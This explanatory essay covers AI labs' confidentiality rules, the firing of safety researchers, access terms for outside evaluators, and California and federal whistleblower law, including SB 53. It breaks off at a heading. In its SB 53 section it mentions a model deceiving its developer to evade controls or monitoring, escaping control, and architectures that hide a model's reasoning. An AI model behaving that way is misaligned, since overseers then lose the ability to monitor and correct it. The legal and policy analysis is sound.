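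A disclosure also cannot be undone, because a rival's engineers cannot forget a design they have understood, and information stops being a trade secret once it becomes public. Even when a company catches the person early, it may struggle to find out how far the information has spread. xAI says that Li let it search his devices and accounts, but that he had changed the password to an important account holding some of the files and had failed to disclose others. An employer in that position can reasonably act on a serious risk before it has proof of harm.

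Foreign governments and competitors may try to recruit insiders or plant them. In 2019 US prosecutors alleged that Saudi Arabia had recruited two Twitter employees to spy on thousands of accounts, including those of Saudi dissidents, according to The Independent's *Arrest of Saudi for lying to FBI shows kingdom's reach in US*. The FBI's investigation of an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, raised a similar worry about AI labs. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recording device inside a television in an executive conference room, according to ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office*. They say he had used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and people's whereabouts, and that OpenAI's security team found a second device in his bag. He was arrested on 9 October 2026.

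It is unclear whether the device recorded anything. OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* reports that he had often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. The court filing does not say whether the royal asked him to plant the device. Alfozan has not been convicted, and the allegations may be wrong.

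Prosecutors say the bug was planted on 28 September, and OpenAI found it in an executive conference room before the month ended. The company fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni at about the same time. No one has reported a connection between the bug and the firings. But finding a bug gives a security team reason to take its other suspicions seriously, and perhaps also makes it more likely to mistake innocent people for spies.

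Some lawmakers want companies to be stricter still. The Vanguard USA reported that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to describe how they vet staff, limit access and prevent the theft of model weights. Suppliers would also have to report any acute national security risk within 72 hours. Congress has not passed the bill.

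People who worry about AI safety have their own reasons to support secrecy. A leaked technique can help other developers move faster, including those who take fewer precautions. If a new architecture makes a model more capable but hides its reasoning, publishing the design might lead rivals to copy it, which is the outcome Balesni and Korbak were trying to prevent. Aschenbrenner complained to OpenAI's board that the company protected its secrets too weakly. A safety researcher can therefore want tighter security and, without contradicting herself, object to how a company used its security rules against her.

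Outside oversight also depends on staff keeping to agreed limits. A company will show an evaluator more of its systems if it trusts both the evaluator and its own employees to respect them. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The fear has some basis because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

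These reasons give a company strong grounds to fire someone who shares a model architecture with an outsider without permission, even if she meant well. They are much weaker grounds for firing someone who disclosed a harmless planning date or sent a message whose contents the company had approved. The arguments about theft and espionage concern information a thief would want, and a thief would not want most confidential information.

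### What staff may tell outside evaluators

Written rules for these conversations are very new. On 18 September 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI fired the three researchers, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that there were not yet any standards for what evaluators working inside a company should be able to see.

Anthropic published its terms for METR the next month. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez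 Anthropic* (2026) reports that staff can share architectural details with internal approval.

Under these terms, an Anthropic employee may speak about anything except a short list of restricted subjects. She does not need permission for each conversation, and she can usually tell in advance whether what she plans to say would break the rule.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish all its safety information, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access so they can publish evidence and conclusions about risk. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, but may not reveal what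 was removed. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with more limited access, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI chose tighter terms for its four outside evaluators in November 2026. They can see some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research, one of the four, to protect its intellectual property, and selects which employees Apollo can speak to.

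An employee outside that group can still approach the evaluators, but the evaluators must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story reposted by Head Topics. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. Even so, an employee who wants to describe a problem her managers are ignoring would have to let the company know she is doing it.

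Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against rumours and employees' mistakes. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its findings. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo called its right to describe the limits on its work essential to the project.

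OpenAI announced these terms more than six weeks after the dismissals, so they cannot be the rules that Korbak and Balesni allegedly broke. They show that OpenAI could specify in writing who may talk to an evaluator and about what.

### Two borderline cases

A memo can leak a secret even after every technical detail has been removed. Suppose a safety researcher writes a memo urging her company to abandon a new model design because people cannot follow the model's reasoning. She deletes the technical details and sends the memo to an outside expert. He can still tell that the company has such a design and is seriously considering it. If that was a secret and he did not already know it, she has leaked it.

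METR ran into a similar problem with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some of the removals were hard to describe without revealing the secret. METR also warns its staff that they can reveal something by denying it. If an evaluator readily says that it has no access to one company's new model but declines to answer about another's, a listener can infer that it has access to the second.

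Deleting the sensitive passages is not enough to show that a document is safe. A better test is to compare what the recipient could work out before and after reading it. Greenblatt already shared the general worry in the proposal that Balesni sent him, so the question is whether he could tell from Balesni's edited version that OpenAI had built or was building a particular design. Neither side has published that version.

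A researcher who fails this test has leaked the information, though it may have been an honest mistake, because authors are poor judges of what a stranger can infer from their work. Companies differ on whether she should lose her job. Meta bans leaks whatever the intent, whereas OpenAI says it forgives mistakes made in good faith.

Suppose a company lets a researcher discuss a project with an outside evaluator, and he does so on Signal, which the company has not approved. If he shares only what the company allowed, he has committed a channel breach but has not leaked anything. Signal encrypts messages, so his choice of app does not expose the contents to anyone else. Korbak describes his own case similarly.

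A company can still have a good reason for the rule, because investigators can check Slack messages but not messages that have disappeared. If it told staff plainly which apps to use, it can fairly discipline someone for making that check impossible. But if it then told colleagues or the public that he had leaked, it would be claiming more than it knows.

### Secrecy rules and ordinary research talk

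A safety researcher might object that any rule broad enough to stop theft will also prohibit normal conversation between researchers, who routinely share drafts with outsiders for comment, compare methods and describe failed experiments. If a contract covers every idea and all know-how, much of this is technically a breach, and the company can decide later which breaches to punish.

This is a fair criticism of many confidentiality agreements, but companies do not need such broad rules to stop theft. xAI says it caught Li by reviewing security logs, which does not require restricting what engineers discuss with their peers. Where someone could reveal a secret in conversation, a company can list the subjects that are off limits, as Anthropic did for METR.

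METR gives its staff examples of what they can say. They may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends. They should avoid remarking that no company has a model close to doing a certain task, since a listener might assume that METR knows this from confidential testing. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also logs and reviews slips and near misses, and encourages people to report possible lapses. Staff are more likely to report a small mistake if they do not expect to be fired for it, which gives the organisation a better chance of limiting the damage.

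Even clear rules can't settle every case, because sometimes the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of a safety risk. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes over what evaluators may publish. For example, if an architecture hides a model's reasoning, competitors would like to know how it works, and safety evaluators need to know so they can assess the risk. If the person who decides whom to tell is always a manager with a product to release, evaluators will probably be told too little.

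According to Hindustan Times' account of the firings, Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how their staff can talk to auditors. Such rules would protect employees who follow them and would also make it easier for a company to justify firing those who do not.

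## Which disclosures general whistleblower law protects

An employee who says her company fired her for speaking up needs to identify a law that protected what she said. For most private-sector staff in California, the broadest such law is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. The original 1984 version covered only reports to the government, and a 2013 amendment extended it to reports inside a company. FindLaw reproduces the current text, which has not changed since January 2024, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code*.

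Under the section, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing information to certain people if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a breach of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. An employer that retaliates can owe her a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation on top of other remedies, and a court can order it to pay her legal fees.

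### Who may receive the report

The employee may report to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, such as her manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct the breach, such as a compliance officer. She may also testify or give information to a public body conducting an inquiry. Reports to an ordinary teammate are not covered.

A memo to the board should be protected, because the board has authority over everyone who works at the company. A memo to only one or two directors would probably be protected too. The company could argue that directors have authority over a researcher only when they act as a body, but California courts read the Labor Code liberally in favour of employees.

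Section 1102.5 does not protect a researcher for telling outside evaluators about a suspected crime, even if the company invited them in. METR's staff, for example, do not fit the statute's list of recipients because they are not a government agency, the lab's employees or its researchers' bosses, even when they have desks and logins at the lab. The researcher is in a stronger legal position if she has already made the same report to a manager.

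Managers at an AI lab usually know about the decision a researcher is complaining about, often because they made it, but California's whistleblower statute can still protect the complaint. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc*, a bartender complained to a nightclub owner that he had not paid her for three shifts, and he fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. A lower court held that she had not "disclosed" anything, since the owner already knew. Liu (2023) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that she had, because legislators had used "disclose" interchangeably with "report" and "complain", and the statute protects reports to people who can correct a violation as well as to those who might discover it. The court added that the lower court's rule would discourage a second employee from supporting a colleague's report.

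The section protects a disclosure whether or not it is part of the employee's duties. Safety researchers look for problems as part of their work, so an employer might otherwise argue that a researcher who wrote one up was unprotected because she was only doing her job.

An employer also breaks the law if it punishes someone because it believes she has made or may make such a report. A company that fires the wrong person for tipping off a regulator is therefore liable. But this does not protect an employee whom the company wrongly suspects of talking to a reporter, because reporters are not among the recipients the law lists. OpenAI's investigators in 2026 were apparently looking for the source of a news story. If they picked the wrong people, that mistake alone would not make section 1102.5 apply.

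### Reasonable cause to believe a law was broken

An employee can be wrong about the law and still be protected. Ettinger (2025), in *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b) needs*, describes a worker who accused his employer of breaking the Equal Pay Act by paying him less than colleagues who did similar work. He had misread the Act, which covers only pay gaps based on gender, race or ethnicity. The company fired him and a jury found in his favour, but the trial judge threw out the whistleblower verdict because of his mistake. An appeal court reversed the judge in December 2025, holding that the worker needed only a reasonable belief that his employer had broken the law.

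She also does not have to name a statute when she complains. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), a prosecutor had told his superiors that he thought a murder defendant was innocent. A state appeals court held that the section could protect him even though he never said outright that continuing the case would be illegal.

However, there must be some law the employee could reasonably think the company had broken. In *Kolla's*, a lawyer the court had appointed to argue the other side warned that a broad reading would turn everyday workplace disputes into whistleblower cases. Liu answered that the section excludes mere disagreements over "discretionary decisions, policy choices, interpersonal dynamics, or other nonactionable issues". Advocate's *Protecting whistleblowers* cites *Patten v. Grant Joint Union High School District* (2005), in which a school employee asked for more staff for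 safety reasons. The court held that this was not whistleblowing because she was not reporting a legal violation.

Many complaints from AI safety researchers are of this kind. A researcher who tells her managers that they tested a model too briefly, or that a new design will make the model's reasoning unreadable, is usually criticising a choice that the law leaves to the company. Section 1102.5 protects a bartender who complains about three shifts' unpaid wages, but it may not protect the researcher even if she correctly warns of a catastrophe, because protection does not depend on how much harm could follow.

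Whistleblower laws can protect employees who report a danger even when no one has broken a law. One federal statute does this for bank employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". California took a step in this direction for AI companies with SB 53, which also turned some safety commitments into legal duties. According to FindLaw, SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 intact, so any employee can rely on the older section when reporting a breach of the new duties.

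### Secrecy rules that block reports

Section 1102.5 also forbids employers to make or enforce any rule that prevents staff from making these reports. In *Doe v. Google Inc* (2020), a California Court of Appeal case, current and former Google employees alleged that the company's confidentiality rules stopped them from disclosing violations to managers, private lawyers or officials. A lower court had dismissed their challenge because it thought the dispute fell under federal labour law. According to JD Supra, the appeal court voted two to one to let it proceed, without deciding whether Google's rules were illegal.

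An AI company that bans staff from sharing confidential information with anyone, and makes no exception for regulators, takes a similar risk. A rule against using Signal for work is probably safe, because staff can still report violations by other means.

Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the San Diego bank BofI, gave confidential information to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the bank's main regulator despite a secrecy agreement. He later sued the bank for retaliation, and it countersued for breach of contract, among other things. In *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2017), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California considered each of Erhart's acts separately.

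The bank could not enforce the confidentiality agreement against Erhart's reports to the regulators, because the public interest in whistleblowing clearly outweighed the bank's interest in secrecy. The judge thought the law might also excuse his copying of many files if he could show that taking them was "reasonably necessary" to support his allegations. She contrasted him with an employee in an earlier case who had copied tens of thousands of pages without opening a single document. Erhart had also emailed his mother a spreadsheet of customers' social security numbers for safekeeping. A jury could excuse that too if it found that he reasonably feared the bank would destroy evidence.

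That ruling only allowed Erhart's defences to go to trial. In *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2020), the same judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California again declined to dismiss the bank's contract claim, so five years after going to the regulators, Erhart still did not know whether he would have to pay his former employer.

### The trade-secret exception

Subdivision (g) of section 1102.5 could remove much of this protection in a leak case. It exempts "rules, regulations, or policies that implement" the confidentiality of "trade secret information" or of information covered by lawyer-client or physician-patient privilege, as well as "actions by employers against employees who violate" that confidentiality.

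A company that fires someone for revealing a trade secret can argue that section 1102.5 does not apply at all, as well as telling a jury that it had a good reason for the firing. If the section does not apply, the employee loses her claim under it, along with its rules on proof, which favour employees.

Courts have said little about how far the trade-secret clause goes. Two federal rulings from 2017 came close to the question but relied on other grounds. In one of them, Erhart's case, the judge thought some of the files he took, such as the bank's strategic plan, were probably trade secrets, but she let him rely on section 1102.5 without discussing subdivision (g).

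The other was *Anheuser-Busch Companies, LLC et al v. Clark*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. James Clark, a former employee of the brewer, had given lawyers a confidential document called "Page 13", which described its beers and brewing processes. The lawyers used it in a class action accusing Anheuser-Busch of overstating the alcohol in its drinks. The court held that section 1102.5 did not protect Clark because he had gone to lawyers and not to a government agency. It relied on older decisions that also denied protection to internal reports, a rule the 2013 amendment changed. But the section still does not list private lawyers among the people to whom disclosures are protected.

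Read most broadly, subdivision (g) removes the section's protection from any employee who reveals a trade secret, no matter who receives it. A lab could then fire a researcher for showing a regulator the design of an illegal and dangerous model. She could argue that telling a secret to someone entitled to know it does not violate its confidentiality. This is a good argument if she told her manager or the board, but a less certain one if she told a government agency. Still, it would be strange for the section to protect reports to agencies but let employers punish employees whose reports contained useful technical evidence.

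The wording also limits the exception. The ban on retaliation covers what an employer believes an employee did, whereas subdivision (g) refers to employees "who violate" confidentiality. A company that only suspects a leak does not clearly qualify for the exception. It would probably have to prove both that the employee revealed something and that it was a trade secret.

Anheuser-Busch supported its trade-secret claim with a sworn statement from the employee in charge of Page 13, who explained what the document contained and how she restricted access to it. Clark said that copies often hung on bulletin boards. The court could not weigh his evidence at that early stage, but a jury could have. By the same standard, OpenAI would have to identify the secret to rely on subdivision (g), and could not just say that someone mishandled "sensitive company information".

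A harder case is an employee who reports a crime to the board and separately leaks a trade secret to a friend. Her company tolerates the leak but fires her over the report. The better reading of subdivision (g) is that it exempts only what an employer does in response to the leak, which would not include this firing. A broader reading would allow the firing because she did leak a trade secret, but then a single leak would leave an employee unprotected whenever she later reported a crime.

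### Federal limits on secrecy agreements

Three sets of federal rules limit what a company can do with its secrecy agreements. Congress created the first in 2016, in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code. It protects people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. An employer that does not mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from the employee under the federal trade-secret act.

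Unlike section 1102.5, the immunity covers an employee who consults a lawyer, which would have mattered to someone in Clark's position. But it protects the employee only from liability and does not stop her employer from firing her. Nor does it excuse her if she broke the law to get the information. Ogletree, a law firm that represents employers, suggests that employers could still consider suing for breach of contract. After *Erhart*, such a suit would be weak if the employee had gone only to a regulator.

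The second is the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that it could fire them if they discussed the interviews without its lawyers' approval. The agency knew of no one whom the warning had stopped from contacting it. A lab that questions its staff about a leak could break the rule with a similar warning.

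The whistleblowers who complained to the SEC about OpenAI in July 2024 relied on this rule. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up SEC rewards for useful tips. They also said the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the agency. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Such a policy does not fix a contract that contradicts it, because a worried employee is likely to look at what she signed.

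The rule applies to private companies like OpenAI as well as publicly traded ones. In 2023 the SEC fined a private energy company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its exit agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards.

The rule concerns securities law, so it would cover a report that a lab had lied to investors about its safety testing, but not one that the testing was poor. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the rule, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, so it does not protect someone who complained only to her managers.

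The third is the National Labor Relations Act, which lets most private-sector employees act together over their pay and working conditions, with or without a union. Lab staff can use it to compare their equity, discuss their exit agreements or complain jointly that managers punish critics. The Act excludes supervisors, so many senior researchers who lead teams cannot rely on it. Section 232.5 of California's Labor Code also protects employees who disclose working conditions, and it has no exception for supervisors. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, it does not let employees reveal trade secrets or proprietary information.

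The risks of an AI model are not obviously a working condition. In 1953 the US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. The technicians were in a pay dispute with the station, but the leaflets did not mention it. A public letter about AI risk alone could go unprotected for the same reason. The "Right to Warn" letter had a stronger claim to protection because it also objected to the signatories' own confidentiality agreements.

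The law is less settled on whether a company can tell staff not to discuss an internal leak investigation. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, approved such a rule in 2019. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), the Board returned in 2023 to judging these rules case by case.

### Disclosure to the press

Employees who go to reporters usually have much less protection. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two Boeing auditors had told the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* about what they saw as weak controls over the company's financial data. Boeing fired them for giving information to the press without permission. They sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. They argued that a news story might eventually bring the information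 to Congress or a regulator. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected this argument because Congress had listed the permitted recipients and left out the media.

In *Erhart*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California applied the same reasoning to every whistleblower statute Erhart had cited, including section 1102.5. The bank had shown only that he communicated with a reporter, not that he gave the reporter anything confidential. If the bank could prove that he had, those statutes would not protect him.

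Federal employees are in a very different position. Robert MacLean was an air marshal, an armed officer who guards passenger flights. In 2003, soon after a briefing about a possible hijacking plot, the Transportation Security Administration cancelled overnight missions to save hotel costs. MacLean complained internally without success, then told a reporter. The agency reversed the decision after members of Congress objected. When it later learned that he was the source, it fired him for disclosing sensitive security information.

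In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled for MacLean by seven votes to two. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects "any disclosure" that a federal employee reasonably believes shows a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, except disclosures "specifically prohibited by law". The agency's regulations banned MacLean's disclosure, but the court held that a regulation is not a "law" under this exception. Otherwise, an agency could avoid the Act by writing a regulation.

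The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees, so staff at private AI labs cannot use it. The Act protected Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who told a reporter about a danger, even though his agency's secrecy rule barred the disclosure. California Labor Code section 1102.5 requires the employee to suspect a violation of law, and it does not list reporters among the protected recipients. Subdivision (g) also excludes employer actions against employees who breach trade secret confidentiality, and a company's own precautions help determine what counts as a trade secret.

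### A security memo and a planning document

Suppose a researcher at a private AI lab in San Francisco tells the board in a memo that the company's security is too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its model weights. Some months later she sends a planning document to three outside researchers for comment, and the company fires her, citing the document. These facts resemble Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI, though a court would need far more detail to decide his case.

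The memo went to people covered by the law. It does not matter that the directors already knew about the weakness, or that security was part of her job. The company would also struggle to rely on subdivision (g), since a board is entitled to know the company's secrets.

Whether section 1102.5 protects her depends on what the memo reported. If she wrote only that the security was poor and that a theft would be dangerous, she was disagreeing with the company about how much to spend on protection, and no general law requires a company to guard its own inventions well. If she wrote that the company had falsely told a government customer that it met a security standard, she could reasonably suspect fraud, and the section would probably protect her. It would probably also protect her if she wrote that hackers could reach customers' personal data, because California law requires businesses to take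 reasonable care of that data.

The planning document is a weaker case because of who received it. The three researchers are not officials or managers at her company, so section 1102.5 would not protect her even if the document described a crime. The federal trade-secret immunity does not cover disclosures to them either, and asking for comments on a plan is not a joint complaint about working conditions. She could argue that the document contained no trade secret, but that would only keep the company from relying on subdivision (g), and an at-will employer can fire someone even for sharing a harmless document.

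She might still win by proving that the company really fired her over the memo, but only if the memo reported a suspected breach of law and not just a danger.

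## What SB 53 and the pending federal bills add for AI staff

Section 1102.5 gives little help to a researcher who warns of a danger that involves no violation of law. California narrowed this gap with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law requires AI developers to publish safety information and the largest of them to follow their own safety plans. It also added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code, which have protected some of these developers' staff from retaliation since 1 January 2026.

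### Which companies and staff SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training of the same model counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large", and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

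*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, named OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI as large. That list now looks too short. Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year by February, according to *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026). The statute counts 2025 revenue, not the current rate, but Anthropic almost certainly passed the $500 million threshold that year too. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue counts towards its total, and Google and Meta pass the revenue test easily. Outsiders can't check the computing test directly because companies seldom publish how much computing they use, but it would be surprising if any of these companies had not crossed 10^26 operations by December 2026.

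The retaliation rules protect only a covered employee, meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death, injury or property loss;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which kills or injures someone;
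- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

LawAI thinks a court could read "responsible" broadly or narrowly. A broad reading would cover much of a company, including anyone who works on information security, because the theft of model weights can mean a loss of property. A narrow reading might cover only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer on an unrelated product who notices a danger is probably outside the definition under either reading, but she can still use section 1102.5 if she reports a violation of the law, including SB 53.

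### Catastrophic danger and broken safety plans

A covered employee may report that a catastrophic risk from her company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. She needs only reasonable cause to believe this, as under section 1102.5.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that anyone could find elsewhere,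 and it does not treat a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

The figures describe how bad the incident could be but set no minimum likelihood, and nobody needs to have been hurt yet. Courts will have to decide what makes a risk "material" or a danger "specific". Safety researchers will probably find it harder to show that a danger is specific. Someone who believes that advanced AI may well kill everyone has not identified a specific danger from her employer's activities. She comes much closer if she reports a test in which one of its models helped novices make a pathogen.

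LawAI mainly objects that the threshold is high and hard to calculate, so people may keep quiet because they can't tell whether they qualify. A risk to 49 lives would not meet it, and even hundreds of deaths might not if they came at different times and through separate channels. The definition also excludes cyberattacks of any scale that a person directs the model to carry out.

A dispute at OpenAI involved safety concerns that SB 53's catastrophic-risk threshold can exclude. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the company fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, a few weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason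 for the firing, harm to children who use a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53 unless it arises in one of the listed ways and on the required scale.

A covered employee may also report that her company has broken the part of SB 53 on safety information, whether or not the violation endangers lives. A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Frontier developers must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

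Under SB 53, a researcher who complains that her company released a model in breach of its own safety commitments is now reporting a violation of law if those commitments are in the company's published framework. The framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft. A researcher who wrote to her board today that the company was neglecting those measures would therefore have a much better claim than Aschenbrenner had in 2024, when no such law existed. But she would need to compare the company's conduct with its framework, and a vaguely worded framework is difficult to breach.

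### Who may hear the report, and what it may contain

SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General, to a federal authority, to a person with authority over the employee, and to another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The bill does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The list leaves out reporters, the public and outside evaluators. It also leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports, although section 1102.5 protects an employee who tells that office about a violation.

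SB 53 also forbids a frontier developer to make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that stops covered employees from making these reports. Section 1102.5 bans only rules, regulations and policies of this kind. SB 53 adds contracts, including those that would block the reports section 1102.5 protects. An AI company can no longer have a covered employee sign away her right to go to the Attorney General, but it can still have her promise not to criticise it in public and not to send confidential drafts to outside researchers.

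Section 1107.1, which contains these protections, does not repeat the trade-secret exception in section 1102.5. That exception applies only to "this section", so an employer could not easily apply it to section 1107.1. The legislature addressed trade secrets elsewhere in SB 53. It let developers remove them from the documents they publish, told state officials to "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before sharing an employee's report, and exempted those reports from public-records requests. These safeguards would have little purpose if an employee lost her protection by including a trade secret in her report.

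SB 53 lacks section 1102.5's exception for trade secrets, so it gives stronger protection to a covered employee who shows the Attorney General a diagram of a dangerous model's architecture. It does not protect someone who sends the same diagram to a friend at a nonprofit, because the friend is not a permitted recipient.

The older law, section 1102.5, forbids retaliation even against someone the employer only believes has made a report. SB 53 is narrower on this point, because section 1107.1 refers only to retaliation against a covered employee "for disclosing" information. If a leak investigation led a company to wrongly suspect a researcher of going to the Attorney General, the researcher would probably have to rely on section 1102.5, which requires a suspected violation of law.

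### Anonymous reports and remedies

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The company must send the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and what it has done in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The "Right to Warn" signatories wanted the anonymous route to reach regulators and an independent expert body as well, which is not required.

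Companies must also tell covered employees about their rights, for example by displaying a notice at work or by sending staff a notice each year and having them acknowledge it.

Under SB 53, an employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger or violation, but she is protected from retaliation only if she meets the stricter test of reasonable cause. According to LawAI, an employee could therefore use the channel properly, have her identity exposed, and have no claim under the statute when the company punishes her. This should seldom hurt a researcher who can explain the technical grounds for her worry, but it is a real risk for someone who reports a rumour so that others can look into it. LawAI also thinks companies will often be able to work out who wrote a report, and nothing in SB 53 expressly stops them from trying.

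Anonymity also makes retaliation harder to prove, because an employee who says she was fired for a report has to show that the company connected it with her. If she hid her identity well, the company can say it didn't know the report was hers.

A covered employee who is fired after reporting a problem can sue under SB 53, and if she wins, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees. She can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could keep her in her job while the case continues. The judge must consider whether her dismissal would frighten other covered employees into silence, and must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. But a temporary injunction cannot stop the company from disciplining her for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". A company that cites a leak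 will say that the leak is unrelated. This is easier to argue if she allegedly leaked a document about a different problem than if her report and the alleged leak involve the same memo.

SB 53 adds no fixed penalty for retaliation beyond the $10,000 per violation already in section 1102.5. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so the state can punish a missed safety test far more heavily than the firing of the person who reported it. LawAI doubts that $10,000 would deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but notes that an employee can also sue for damages. If the employee has a large equity stake, those damages could be many times the penalty. SB 53 probably also provides the statutory policy that a fired employee needs to claim wrongful discharge.

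These protections do not cover contractors. AI companies often hire them to attack a model in search of weaknesses ("red-teaming") or to run safety evaluations, and some stay for long periods. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full time for one company might persuade a court that she is an employee. California law helps her because it generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise.

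That argument would not work for outside evaluators such as METR's staff, who really do work for someone else. If a lab cut off an evaluator's access after an unwelcome finding, SB 53 would give the evaluator no claim. In September 2026 Newsom signed two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up certification for independent AI evaluators and a register of AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Certification does not by itself make a private evaluator a public authority, so a lab employee who confides in one still gains no protection under section 1107.1.

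It is too early to know how many people have used SB 53. The Attorney General's first yearly summary of covered employees' reports is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### The 2026 warnings at OpenAI

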